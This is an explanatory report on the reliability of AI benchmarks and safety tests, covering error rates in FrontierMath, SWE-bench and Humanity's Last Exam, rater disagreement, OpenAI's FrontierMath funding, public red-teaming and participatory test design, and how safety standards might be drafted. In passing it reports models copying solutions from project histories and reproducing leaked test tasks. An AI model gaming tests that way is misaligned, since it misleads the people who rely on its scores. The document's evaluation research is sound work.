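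| Test | Items | Where the items came from | What the later check found |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 350 | Mathematicians wrote them and others reviewed them | Errors in 147 (42%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Public software projects, with three developers screening each | At least 82 flawed (16%) |
| SWE-bench Pro (public part) | 731 | Software projects, extracted automatically | 200 to 249 broken (27–34%) |
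| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | Specialists in many subjects | 668 sound, 1,143 repaired, 689 unresolved |

In 2024, Epoch AI reviewed a random sample of FrontierMath problems a second time and estimated that about 1 in 20 needed correcting. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch then corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Together these made up 42% of the set, about eight times the original estimate. The rate was 38% among the hardest problems and 43% among the others.

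The first estimate was probably low because the reviewers had little to compare the official answers with. When Epoch launched the test in November 2024, no model it tried could solve more than 2% of the problems, so a model's disagreement with an official answer was weak evidence of an error. Once models could solve many of the problems, a disagreement became a reason to recheck the official answer. The set also grew between the two estimates, so the estimates don't cover quite the same problems.

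SWE-bench Verified shows that even strict screening can miss a lot. Its tasks came from bug reports in public software projects and were not written by experts. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from an earlier version. Three developers looked at each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them saw a serious problem, which removed 68% of the tasks.

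OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the remaining tasks, which one of its models had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). The rate for the whole test would be lower, since flawed tasks are more common among those that models fail. The 82 tasks make up 16% of the 500, and the tasks OpenAI did not audit may include more flawed ones. In one task, the hidden checks required a function called "get_annotation", a name the instructions never mentioned, so a model could solve the problem and still fail.

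OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation five months later. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them broken, while teams of five engineers found 249. According to the post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outsider had already audited the test and judged 15–24% of its tasks unsolvable, but got no reply after telling the maintainers.

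The best score on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks had rejected every correct solution, no model could have scored above 70% by solving the problems as described. Some broken tasks instead accepted incomplete solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models also copied solutions from the projects' histories, which had already led the testing firm Artificial Analysis to drop SWE-bench Pro.

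Humanity's Last Exam has had two independent checks. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked 321 chemistry and biology questions using its own agent and outside experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. Published papers can be wrong too, so a contradiction doesn't prove that an official answer is wrong, but a contradicted answer is a poor basis for marking a model down.

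The second check, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,500 questions and confirmed only 27% of them as originally written. The other 73% didn't necessarily have wrong answers, because some repairs dealt with ambiguous wording or formatting, and many of the unresolved questions needed expertise that the team lacked. Models scored an average of 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised test, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions that had contained errors in the wording or the answer.

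Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, some on its Qwen models, so they had an interest in finding that models did better than their scores suggested. But they published the revised questions and a record of the changes, so rivals can check both.

### Why difficult tests collect bad questions

Humanity's Last Exam accepted only questions that leading models got wrong. This kept the test difficult, but it also favoured questions with wrong official answers, because even a perfect model would be marked wrong on them.

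For example, specialists might submit 1,000 questions and make mistakes in only 5% of the answers. If models correctly answer 90% of the 950 sound questions, the builders discard those and keep the other 95. They also keep all 50 faulty questions, because the models' answers don't match the official ones. About a third of the finished test is then faulty.

Careful checking after this stage could remove most of the faulty questions. But the expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

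### What a wrong answer can do to a safety decision

Tests of ability matter for safety because companies use them to decide whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI used SWE-bench under its safety framework to track how well models could act on their own. In 2024, it worried that faulty tasks were making models look less capable than they were. The best score of its GPT-4o model rose from 16% on the original test to 33.2% on a version screened for faulty tasks.

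Mistakes in a test's official answers could also hide a dangerous ability. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 50% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, and 30% of the official answers are wrong. A model that knows the right answer to 60% of the questions will score about 42%, so the company will release it without the safeguards.

Leaked answers, by contrast, raise scores. OpenAI found that all three models it checked, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce details of some SWE-bench Verified tasks or their solutions. On a test of dangerous abilities, leaks would make a model look more dangerous than it is, which is wasteful but fairly safe. They would make it look safer than it is on a test of refusals. The two kinds of error do not necessarily cancel out.

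### What 210 safety benchmarks leave out

A safety test with no wrong answers can still have low construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what its name suggests. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only risks that researchers already understood, such as known tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. Only two were designed to find risks that nobody had anticipated. About two-thirds tested models with single messages, although people often approach a dangerous subject gradually over a conversation.

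The benchmarks also rarely measure how much harm a failure would cause. Yu and colleagues found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, under which telling a rude joke may lower a model's score as much as explaining how to make a nerve agent. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those included a principled reason for the levels they used.

Pass rates also don't reflect how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. The table applies their formula to their figures for an older model, Claude 3 Haiku.

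| Type of request | Refused in the test | Share of real conversations | Not refused, per 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The refusal rates all look fairly high, but the results in the last column differ by a factor of about 800. (Yu and colleagues print different results for the last two rows, which don't follow from their formula.) The ranking doesn't account for severity, and one bad reply about self-harm may matter more than hundreds of sexual stories. It also depends on real requests on each subject resembling the ones in the test, which is doubtful.

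The review gives a rarely used benchmark the same weight as one that every developer runs, so it describes what researchers have published better than what companies rely on. Yu and colleagues say that their hand counts show trends but are not precise. A narrow benchmark can still be useful. A developer could combine a test of known tricks with a search for new ones, but would need to know what each leaves out. Only 34% of the benchmarks listed the risks they did not cover.

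### When experts can't agree on the answer

For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. One had built a mental health benchmark and found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm. He had to organise group discussions and several rounds of labelling before they agreed well enough.

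The five developers interpreted such disagreement differently. Some saw it as a problem to solve, since a test can't be valid if its labels depend on who wrote them. Another thought it reflected real differences between people, and she wanted benchmarks to record a range of views. For example, a stereotype that offends people in one country may mean nothing in another.

Experts can reasonably disagree, and removing their disagreement from a test can make it worse. Suppose five psychiatrists label 100 chatbot replies, agreeing on 60 and splitting on 40. If the developer drops the 40, inter-rater reliability looks excellent, but the test contains only the easy cases. If the developer keeps them and uses the majority's label, a reply that three psychiatrists called harmful counts the same as one that all five did. Recording the split would preserve this information, although a company deciding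 whether to release a model would still have to choose a cut-off.

### The tests that companies use instead

The industry developers Li and colleagues interviewed said they didn't use published benchmarks for their own safety decisions. They relied on internal tests, usage records, user feedback, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. One described these methods as constantly adapting. By contrast, only one of the five regularly updated his published benchmark. He thought models would learn any prompt he published, so he gave each dataset an expiry date.

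The others had little reason to do the same. One had planned to maintain his benchmark but never found out whether anyone was using it. Li and colleagues suggest that a body such as the US standards agency NIST could collect information on benchmark use and pass it on.

These accounts come from five people, recruited mostly through the researchers' contacts and social media, so they can't show how common any of this is. The five were also describing their own work and may have wanted to present it favourably. Published tests still matter for measuring ability, since SWE-bench Verified became a standard result for companies to report with new models.

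Companies' internal tests can be closer to what users do, but outsiders can't correct them. Someone with no connection to SWE-bench Pro could audit it because 731 of its tasks were public. Nobody outside a company can check whether a third of the items in its private safety test are broken, or whether the company replaced the test after a bad result.

### When a developer pays for the test

Working with a developer can improve a published test, but the developer also gains when its models score well. OpenAI paid for most of FrontierMath and contributed technical expertise, and it later paid for the expensive audits of the two coding tests.

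Epoch announced the math benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024 without disclosing OpenAI's funding, because their agreement required OpenAI's permission to do so. OpenAI gave permission shortly before it announced o3, which scored 25.2% on the benchmark, up from a previous best of 2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* cites a claim that the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role.

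Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that many contributors had not known about OpenAI's involvement. It explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see all the problems and solutions except the solutions to 50 that Epoch was setting aside. Epoch admitted that it should have told contributors more, and said that its agreement with OpenAI had allowed it to tell them an AI company was paying.

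In the discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. A sceptic replied that Epoch should get this in writing. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but a developer can benefit from access to the test without training on the answers. A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* pointed out that being able to run the test at any time helps a company see which changes improve its models.

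The 50 withheld solutions are a useful but weak safeguard. If a model can really solve 25% of such problems, it could easily score anywhere from 13% to 37% on a set of 50 by chance. Comparing its score on these problems with its score on the others would reveal blatant cheating but could miss an unfair advantage of several percentage points. OpenAI also received the statements of the 50 problems, so it could in principle have hired mathematicians to solve them.

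The mathematicians had the expertise to write the problems, but many didn't know enough about the arrangement to decide whether to take part. Epoch has promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they start. This would let them refuse, but OpenAI would still have an advantage over competitors that can't see the problems.

### A benchmark from a consortium

A consortium can keep a test from depending on one company. MLCommons, a non-profit engineering consortium, produces a safety benchmark called AILuminate. Its working group on AI risk and reliability develops its safety tests, and outsiders can join the group to work on the tests and their documentation. MLCommons says this is easier than joining an ISO committee through a national standards body. It also argues that open benchmarks let start-ups and universities use the same tests as large companies without paying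 licence fees.

Two international standards on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119-2 and 42119-3, cite benchmarks from the MLCommons consortium as examples. MLCommons is now helping to write another, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on what makes a benchmark good.

One criticism is that MLCommons is helping to set the criteria for judging its own products. Its experience is relevant, and the national bodies still have to approve the text, but its experts may favour methods they already use. MLCommons itself repeats the saying that "standards are made by those in the room". People who build and sell AI have more reason to join such a group than people who are only affected by AI.

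Formal recognition also doesn't resolve the criticisms in Yu and colleagues' review. A standard can cite a benchmark as an example of consistent testing without evidence that its scores predict harm. Many companies could agree on a test because it is fair to all of them, even if it misses the risks that matter most to their customers.

### Would more reviewers help?

More reviewers would catch more wrong answers, but perhaps fewer than expected. If each reviewer independently notices 60% of faulty items, three reviewers will miss only about 6 out of 100. But reviewers who read the same official solution may overlook the same mistakes. Suppose 20 of the 100 faults can be found only by trying a different solution, and each reviewer notices 60% of the rest. Three reviewers who rely on the official solution will then miss about 25 faults, and even a hundred would miss 20.

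The recent audits suggest that a different kind of review helps more. The developers who screened SWE-bench Verified read the tasks and their checks, while the later auditors started with tasks that a model kept failing. Epoch used AI to find suspicious problems and people to confirm them. On SWE-bench Pro, AI agents supervised by a researcher found most of the broken tasks, but teams of engineers named overly lenient checks as the main fault more than twice as often (in 9.4% of all tasks, against 4.1%).

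Inviting the public to report mistakes also helps, but how much depends on who responds. Soon after the exam's release, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Results* offered rewards for finding serious errors, yet FutureHouse and Zhai et al. still found many later. Someone also has to act on the reports, and apparently no one acted on the outsider's audit of SWE-bench Pro.

Adding reviewers can't prevent leaks, and it increases the number of people who have seen the secret items. It also can't remove a genuine disagreement about harm, though it can help measure it, and including members of the public would probably reveal more of it. When a test has low construct validity, who the reviewers are and what they are allowed to change matter more than how many there are. For example, if a hundred psychiatrists check a test of single messages but are allowed to change only the labels, the test will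 still leave out the teenager who reveals a problem gradually over several messages.

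## What changes when the public helps write an AI safety test?

Members of the public can choose what an AI safety test covers, write its questions, or judge a model's answers. Those who have done so have raised subjects that developers' own texts left out. There is much less evidence that their involvement makes models safer or leads developers to take a test more seriously.

### A health test from India

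*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of how well chatbots answer health questions in India, in which the public did all three jobs. The project, Samiksha, brought together Karya (which offers paid data work to people with few opportunities), the Collective Intelligence Project (which promotes public involvement in AI) and Microsoft's Indian research lab. They ran a pilot between June and August 2025.

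1. Choosing what to test. The researchers interviewed people from five civil society organisations that work on health, four of which had already launched a chatbot. The interviewees described what people ask and what a good answer looks like. The researchers turned this into eight topics, such as maternal health, plus a catch-all.
2. Writing the questions. Karya recruited 15 data workers, five for each of three languages (Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam). It paid them 10 rupees, roughly 12 US cents, per question, and they wrote 810.
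3. Judging the answers. A group of 23 native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated three models' answers for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. They also compared answers in pairs and picked the better one.

Samiksha's questions are quite different from those in an earlier Indian medical benchmark, which is made up of translated multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. One Samiksha question asks whether women who wear jeans at night are less likely to have children. Another comes from someone with diabetes who doesn't feel like taking medicine and wants to control it some other way. A model that can pass a medical exam could still give this person dangerous advice.

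The researchers decided not to write official answers, partly because writing them would have taken experts a lot of time and partly because many of the questions have no single right answer. Samiksha therefore has none of the wrong official answers that spoiled so many expert-written tests, but its scores depend entirely on the judges.

The researchers also had two AI models judge the same answers. The AI judges gave nearly everything close to full marks. Their scores correlated at about 0.4 with each other but only 0.13 with people's scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. People gave the highest scores to Qwen3, a Chinese model, while GPT-4o, one of the AI judges, gave the highest scores to Sarvam-M, an Indian model, so replacing the human judges with GPT-4o would have changed the winner.

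Hamna and colleagues conclude that AI judges can't replace people here, because people penalised missing information and subtle mistakes that the AI judges overlooked. They may be right, but the correlation between human and AI ratings would also be low if the human ratings were inconsistent, and the workers said they found accuracy hard to judge. Ratings from doctors would help show which judges were more reliable, and the researchers plan to recruit experts for later rounds.

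The organisers also influenced the questions more than they intended. After they gave an example about snakebites, several workers wrote about rat bites. The invented questions tended to be less urgent than those people ask in practice, which is a weakness in a safety test. The workers also translated 260 questions from a real chatbot's records, but the researchers left these out of the evaluation because many made little sense outside the original conversation.

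The project has since grown. Microsoft says the first full version has more than 20,000 data points in 11 languages, and that people have used it for 100,000 evaluations.

### Inviting people to attack a model

Members of the public can also test models directly by trying to make them fail. In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a large computer security conference, attacked models from several leading developers at an event that the White House had promoted. Adversarial Nibbler, a contest launched a month earlier, collected prompts that made image generators produce unsafe pictures. In February 2024, organisers in Tulsa, Oklahoma, ran a more collaborative event where participants both attacked models and tried out everyday uses of AI in Black communities.

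Public red-teaming events are good at finding failures but bad at measuring how common those failures are. Suppose visitors report 300 successful attacks, and 250 of them are versions of the same trick. The developer has found at most 51 different weaknesses, and still doesn't know how often an ordinary user would run into any of them.

Organisers can turn the successful attacks into a benchmark by removing duplicates and trying the rest on other models. But this is unfair to the model originally attacked, because it failed every item. Humanity's Last Exam had a similar problem because it kept only questions that leading models got wrong. A fairer benchmark would include attacks on several models, along with unsuccessful attacks.

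### A public constitution and a company's own

The most careful comparison between a public text and a developer's concerns rules for training a model, not a test. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles such as "Choose the response that is least negative, insulting, harassing, or hateful". During training, an AI model uses these principles to decide which of two possible responses is better. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked the public to write such a list:

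1. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI.
2. Participants voted on statements about how an AI should behave. After 30 votes, they could add statements of their own. They submitted 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and rules that this kind of training can't teach, which left 275.
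4. They sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and scored each statement by how well it did in both groups.
5. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.
6. They trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

The score in the fourth step is the share of the first group that agrees multiplied by the share of the second that agrees. A statement with 75% support in both groups scores 0.56, while one with 95% support in the first group and 45% in the second scores 0.43. If the first group is twice as large as the second, the second statement has more supporters overall (78% to 75%) but still ranks lower.

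*Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2026 legal analysis, objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. It is much stricter than a simple majority, since the lowest score that made the list was 0.723, which requires about 85% support in each group if the two support it equally. But the objection still has some force because the groups are voting blocs, and people who use wheelchairs, for instance, could be a small minority in both and lose every vote that matters to them.

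The strict rule also leaves out the most contested subjects. Anthropic cites two opposing statements, one putting the common good ahead of individual rights and the other putting individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The public constitution included neither because they lacked enough support across the groups. Consensus committees can drop divisive requirements in the same way.

The public's constitution and Anthropic's shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible, including to people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour, while Anthropic's more often described what to avoid.

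| Measure | Model trained on the public's rules | Model trained on Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0 | 22 |

The public's model also showed less social bias in all nine categories of a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when it has too little information. The improvement was especially large for disability. This fits the public's emphasis on accessibility, but the researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so chance may account for some of the difference.

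Huang and colleagues interpret the harmlessness result, however, as slightly favouring Anthropic's rules, although they call the score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another. The scores work like chess ratings, so the 22-point gap means people would prefer the model trained on Anthropic's rules about 53% of the time. The gap was only just statistically significant. Overall, the public's rules seem to have reduced bias without making the model much better or worse in other ways.

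None of these measurements shows how closely the model followed the public's rules. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, noted that researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model follows a particular principle in its constitution.

Anthropic later added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped with the constitution Anthropic published in 2026, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. Anthropic says publishing the text lets people give useful feedback. This process is closer to expert drafting with consultation than to the 2023 experiment.

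### When raters disagree

Even psychiatrists disagree about which chatbot replies are harmful, so a broader group will probably disagree more. Low inter-rater reliability may result from a vague question or from real differences in values.

In an invented example, a model gives 100 answers and passes a safety test if no more than 15 are counted as harmful. Every rater flags the same 10. A group that makes up 40% of the raters also flags 20 more, which everyone else finds acceptable. The model passes with 10 failures if a majority must flag an answer for it to count, but fails with 30 if the group's flags are enough.

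| Answers | Larger group (60%) | Smaller group (40%) | If an overall majority decides | If any group's majority is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Harmful | Harmful | 10 fail | 10 fail |
| 20 | Acceptable | Harmful | 20 pass | 20 fail |
| 70 | Acceptable | Acceptable | 70 pass | 70 pass |
| Total failures | | | 10 | 30 |
| Result | | | Model passes | Model fails |

The model and the raters are the same under both rules, so the difference in results comes from the rule. Under the first rule, the result also depends on who is recruited. If the organisers had recruited enough people from the smaller group to make it 55% of the raters, the overall majority would also have found 30 failures.

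A common measure of inter-rater reliability, Cohen's kappa, adjusts for agreement that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two people from different groups agree on 80 of the 100 answers. One flags 10% and the other 30%, so by chance they would both flag 3% and both accept 63%, agreeing on 66%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.66) ÷ (1 − 0.66), or about 0.41. Two people from the same group always agree, so their kappa is 1.

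If the question were vague, people in the same group would also disagree with each other. High agreement within groups and low agreement between them suggest that the groups see the answers differently. That could still be because they know different things, rather than because they hold different values. For example, the 20 disputed answers might contain an insult that only the smaller group recognises. Organisers could explain the insult to everyone and ask them to vote again. If the larger group still finds the answers acceptable, the disagreement is probably about values.

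Letting any group fail an answer protects minorities, but it can also magnify mistakes. Suppose there are ten groups of three raters, and an answer fails if at least two people in any one group flag it. If each rater wrongly flags 10% of harmless answers at random, each group would fail only 2.8% of them on average, but about 25% would fail overall. Larger groups would mostly solve this, but they cost more.

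Someone also has to choose the pass mark. At a panel on AI standards in February 2026, summarised in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026), Rebecca Weiss of the benchmarking consortium MLCommons said that deciding what is "good enough" needs broad agreement. A project could invite the public to judge every answer and still let the developer choose a pass mark that its model is sure to meet. Publishing each group's results separately would at least let outsiders see whether a different rule or pass mark would have changed whether the model passed.

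### What local people know, and what they don't

The strongest practical reason to involve the public is that people know about harms distant experts may never have encountered. In Shaastra's *Marking benchmarks* (2026), a researcher in Madras asks whether models built in Western societies would recognise scams common in India, which often involve mobile payments and one-time passwords. Someone who has received a scam message like this can write a realistic test question about it.

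The Collective Intelligence Project's *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations* argues that companies can't check from San Francisco whether AI works in every clinic in Mumbai or classroom in Montana. It gives doctors and teachers, who are experts in their own work but not in AI, as examples of people who could contribute. The project has built Weval, a free platform where people can publish tests based on this kind of knowledge. According to its *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals*, the tests on Weval already cover subjects such as mental health and regional law.

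Critics can reply that participants are rarely typical. Samiksha's 15 question writers were aged 19 to 36, all but one had been to university, and all used chatbots regularly. They still wrote questions about caring for old people, in a country where many old people have never used a chatbot. Huang and colleagues excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, although it may mislead them more easily.

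How much a representative sample matters depends on what participants are asked to do. To find harms, a project needs people with varied experiences, and ten people who have each encountered a different scam may be more useful than a thousand who match the census. But if people are voting on whether an answer is acceptable, an unrepresentative group can change the result, as in the invented example. Small teams of developers are also unrepresentative, so an imperfect public sample isn't a reason to leave the decision to them.

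Cost seems to be a weaker objection, since the amounts are small for a large AI developer. At Samiksha's rates, writing all 810 questions cost about 8,100 rupees, or less than $100. Its 100,000 later evaluations would have cost about 2 million rupees, or $23,000, if the organisers paid the pilot's rate of 20 rupees each. Training and supervision probably cost more, because writing questions from scratch was new to the workers, and coordinators tutored them individually and gave them repeated feedback. The civil society organisations worked unpaid and had time for only a few hours of interviews, so a larger project would have to pay them or ask very little of them.

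Keeping a test secret is also hard when many people help write it. According to a presentation at NeurIPS, an AI conference, test builders should involve the people who will use a system, but should avoid releasing a benchmark if important decisions depend on it. Organisers can do both by dividing up the work. Each Samiksha writer produced about 54 questions, so a writer who leaked all of theirs would expose only 7% of the test.

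The most serious objection concerns rare or technical dangers. Most people can't tell whether an answer would help someone make a pathogen, and local experience rarely covers this. Even with ordinary health questions, Samiksha's workers struggled to judge accuracy. A public panel might therefore pass a dangerous answer because it was polite and easy to read.

People also find it hard to judge a danger that appears only at scale. One persuasive political message may seem harmless to the person rating it, while a million of them could affect an election. The public can still say how much they fear that outcome and what they would give up to prevent it, but these are different questions from whether a particular answer is dangerous.

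### Participation for show

Supporters also argue that people affected by AI have a right to a say in how companies test it, whether or not their input improves the test. This argument holds only if participants have some influence. Without it, a company can use their presence to make its own decisions look democratic. *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* (Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) describes a related concern, "diversity-washing", in which superficial efforts at inclusion hide deeper unfairness or bypass a community's consent.

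OpenAI consulted the public on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to at least five prompts. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of an AI model applying the Model Spec. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

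OpenAI's researchers, with help from AI models, turned the disagreements into proposed changes. Internal reviewers then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. It also said it was less likely to adopt changes to its higher-level rules, so participants had the least influence over its most authoritative rules.

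In this report's terms, the exercise was a consultation, though one done in good faith. OpenAI published the data and disclosed most of these limits itself. It also had reason to be cautious, since participants had judged individual answers without considering wider risks, such as whether a permissive rule would allow mass manipulation. But the 80% figure can't show that the public approves of the Model Spec, because the participants never read it and OpenAI chose the prompts they saw.

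| Project | What the public did | Who made the final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Samiksha | Suggested topics, wrote questions and judged answers | The researchers, who set the rating scale and chose which questions to use |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Proposed rules and voted on them | The votes decided the ranking, but the researchers removed statements and set the cut-off |
| OpenAI's consultation | Ranked answers and explained their choices | OpenAI's internal reviewers |

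The public's influence was clearest in Collective Constitutional AI, because the researchers had chosen a rule for turning votes into text. But the resulting model was an experiment, and Anthropic credited the research with only one addition to the constitution it used for Claude 3. That addition may still matter more than the public's larger influence on the experimental constitution, because the company put it to use.

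Public attack events raise a further problem because developers get something valuable from the participants. Some people enjoyed the DEF CON event and learned a lot, but one student in such a competition worried that the companies would gain more from participants' data than from their opinions. Organisers could partly address this concern by explaining in advance who will own the results and later reporting what the companies fixed.

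### Do developers use public tests more?

None of these projects tested whether public help in writing a test makes developers more likely to use it or do well on it. Huang and colleagues instead compared models trained on different rules, and Hamna and colleagues compared three existing models on one test.

The goal-setting experiments give little reason to expect such an effect, because their participants helped set their own goals. In Samiksha, patients' representatives and chatbot users shaped the test, but the companies whose models it graded did not. If taking part makes people more committed, it should have had that effect on the question writers, who don't build the models.

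Public involvement might still influence developers in other ways. A company may find it harder to dismiss a bad result when thousands of its users complain, and it may want a test that helps it sell products in a new market. The Collective Intelligence Project says it is working with AI companies on regional benchmarks, which could make those companies more willing to use them. But some developers prefer internal tests and would have to be persuaded to use a public one.

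Developers can also write their own local tests. OpenAI's IndQA has 2,278 questions about Indian culture and everyday life in 12 languages, according to Gupta's *OpenAI launches IndQA*. At the February panel, OpenAI's head of standards work called for more community participation in language testing. IndQA and the Samiksha pilot cover different subjects, so comparing their scores wouldn't show which way of drafting works better.

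A more informative study would ask experts and a public panel to write separate tests on the same subject, with the same budget and number of questions. Researchers could then offer both tests to developers and record which ones the developers used, what they changed in response, and whether users later reported fewer harms. The researchers would also need to keep some questions in each test secret.

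## How should an evaluation suite or safety standard for frontier AI be drafted?

A safety standard or evaluation suite involves at least seven decisions, and drafters can use a different procedure for each. The people who know most about one decision may know little about the next, and some have a financial interest in the answer. The table gives the procedure that seems best for each decision. Most of the entries are at least partly inference, because nobody has compared drafting procedures on a frontier AI standard.

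| Decision | Who has the knowledge | Who has an interest in the answer | Procedure favoured | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Specialists for technical dangers, users for everyday harms | Developers gain from a narrow scope | Anyone proposes subjects, a small group chooses | Evidence on proposals, inference on choosing |
| Acceptable risk | Specialists can estimate risks, but have no special standing on how much to accept | Developers, and everyone exposed | A government decides after public deliberation | Inference |
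| Test items | Specialists, plus local people for everyday harms | Developers gain from familiar items | Expert drafting, then independent rechecking | Strong evidence that first drafts contain errors |
| Scoring | Statisticians and test designers | Developers | Expert drafting with consultation | Mostly inference |
| Pass mark | Specialists can say what a score implies | Developers, very directly | Whoever set the acceptable risk, before any scores exist | Inference |
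| Secrecy | Security and testing specialists | Developers want access, critics want scrutiny | A custodian that doesn't build models | Some evidence |
| Revision | Testers and people who find faults | Anyone the current text constrains | Experts fix errors, and the government decides on changes to acceptable risk | Some evidence |

### Scope and acceptable risk

Outsiders seem to be most useful at the start of drafting. Samiksha's workers and the voters on the public constitution both raised subjects that specialists' texts had neglected. But the UN's list of goals grew to 169 targets because governments that proposed a subject could also insist on it. Proposing subjects and choosing among them should therefore be separate jobs. Announcing a maximum number of subjects in advance would force the drafters to choose, and they could publish what they left out and why.

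Setting an acceptable level of risk is harder. A virologist may be able to estimate how much a model raises the chance of an outbreak, but that doesn't qualify them to decide what chance everyone else should live with. Companies have mostly avoided the question in their own safety frameworks, and the standards experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed listed value-laden issues among the weaknesses of traditional standards bodies. Governments are the remaining option, and they are at least accountable to some of the people at risk.

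It is less clear which governments should write standards together. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups of countries that could do so. It rates the ten countries and the EU that signed a declaration in Seoul as fast and expert but low on legitimacy. It rates the broad membership of ISO/IEC's AI committee as slow and low on expertise but high on legitimacy. A group built around the United States and China falls in between on speed and legitimacy. The paper proposes that safety thresholds be set by the Seoul group, whose members have similar values and appetite for risk.

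These ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement. A pathogen would also spread beyond the countries that had agreed on the threshold, so people elsewhere would bear a risk that others had accepted for them. Still, the wider committee might take years to agree, and in the meantime each company would choose its own threshold. A reasonable compromise is for the smaller group to act first and publish its reasons, so other countries can demand a stricter threshold.

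### Scores and pass marks

A pass mark expresses the acceptable level of risk as a number. Specialists have to work out that number, but they should do it before seeing the results, because afterwards everyone knows which companies would fail at a given mark.

The number of test items matters too. Suppose a model needs extra safeguards if it can answer at least 50% of all dangerous questions of some kind, and it answers 45% of a test with 200 such questions. Because the test is only a sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 52%, so the model might need the safeguards. A cautious rule would waive them only when the top of this range is below 50%. The model would then have to score 43% or less on a 200-question test, while 45% would be low enough on a 600-question test.

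Whoever sets the acceptable risk should choose between the cautious rule and the simple one, because the simple rule places the burden of uncertainty on the public and the cautious rule places it on the developer. Statisticians can calculate the range. NIST, the US standards agency, has published methods for doing this more precisely, which it tried on 22 models and three common benchmarks.

### Who keeps the questions, and who can change them

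OpenAI's access to FrontierMath is a good reason not to let a developer own the test used to evaluate its models. A custodian with no model to sell could own the test instead. NIST started a programme of this kind in July 2026. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, outside groups submit questions in their own field, NIST tests models on the questions without letting anyone train on them, and the groups learn how leading models did. The first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public safety. The same arrangement could work for safety tests, though a custodian would need outsiders to check its questions for errors.

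A standard or evaluation suite needs a fast process for correcting errors and a slower one for other changes. ISO and IEC typically revise a standard every five years, although a committee can start sooner. That is too long to leave broken items in a test, so a small expert group should be able to correct mistakes immediately. But that group shouldn't be able to raise the acceptable level of risk as part of a correction, and neither should the companies, given how Anthropic rewrote its own pledge.

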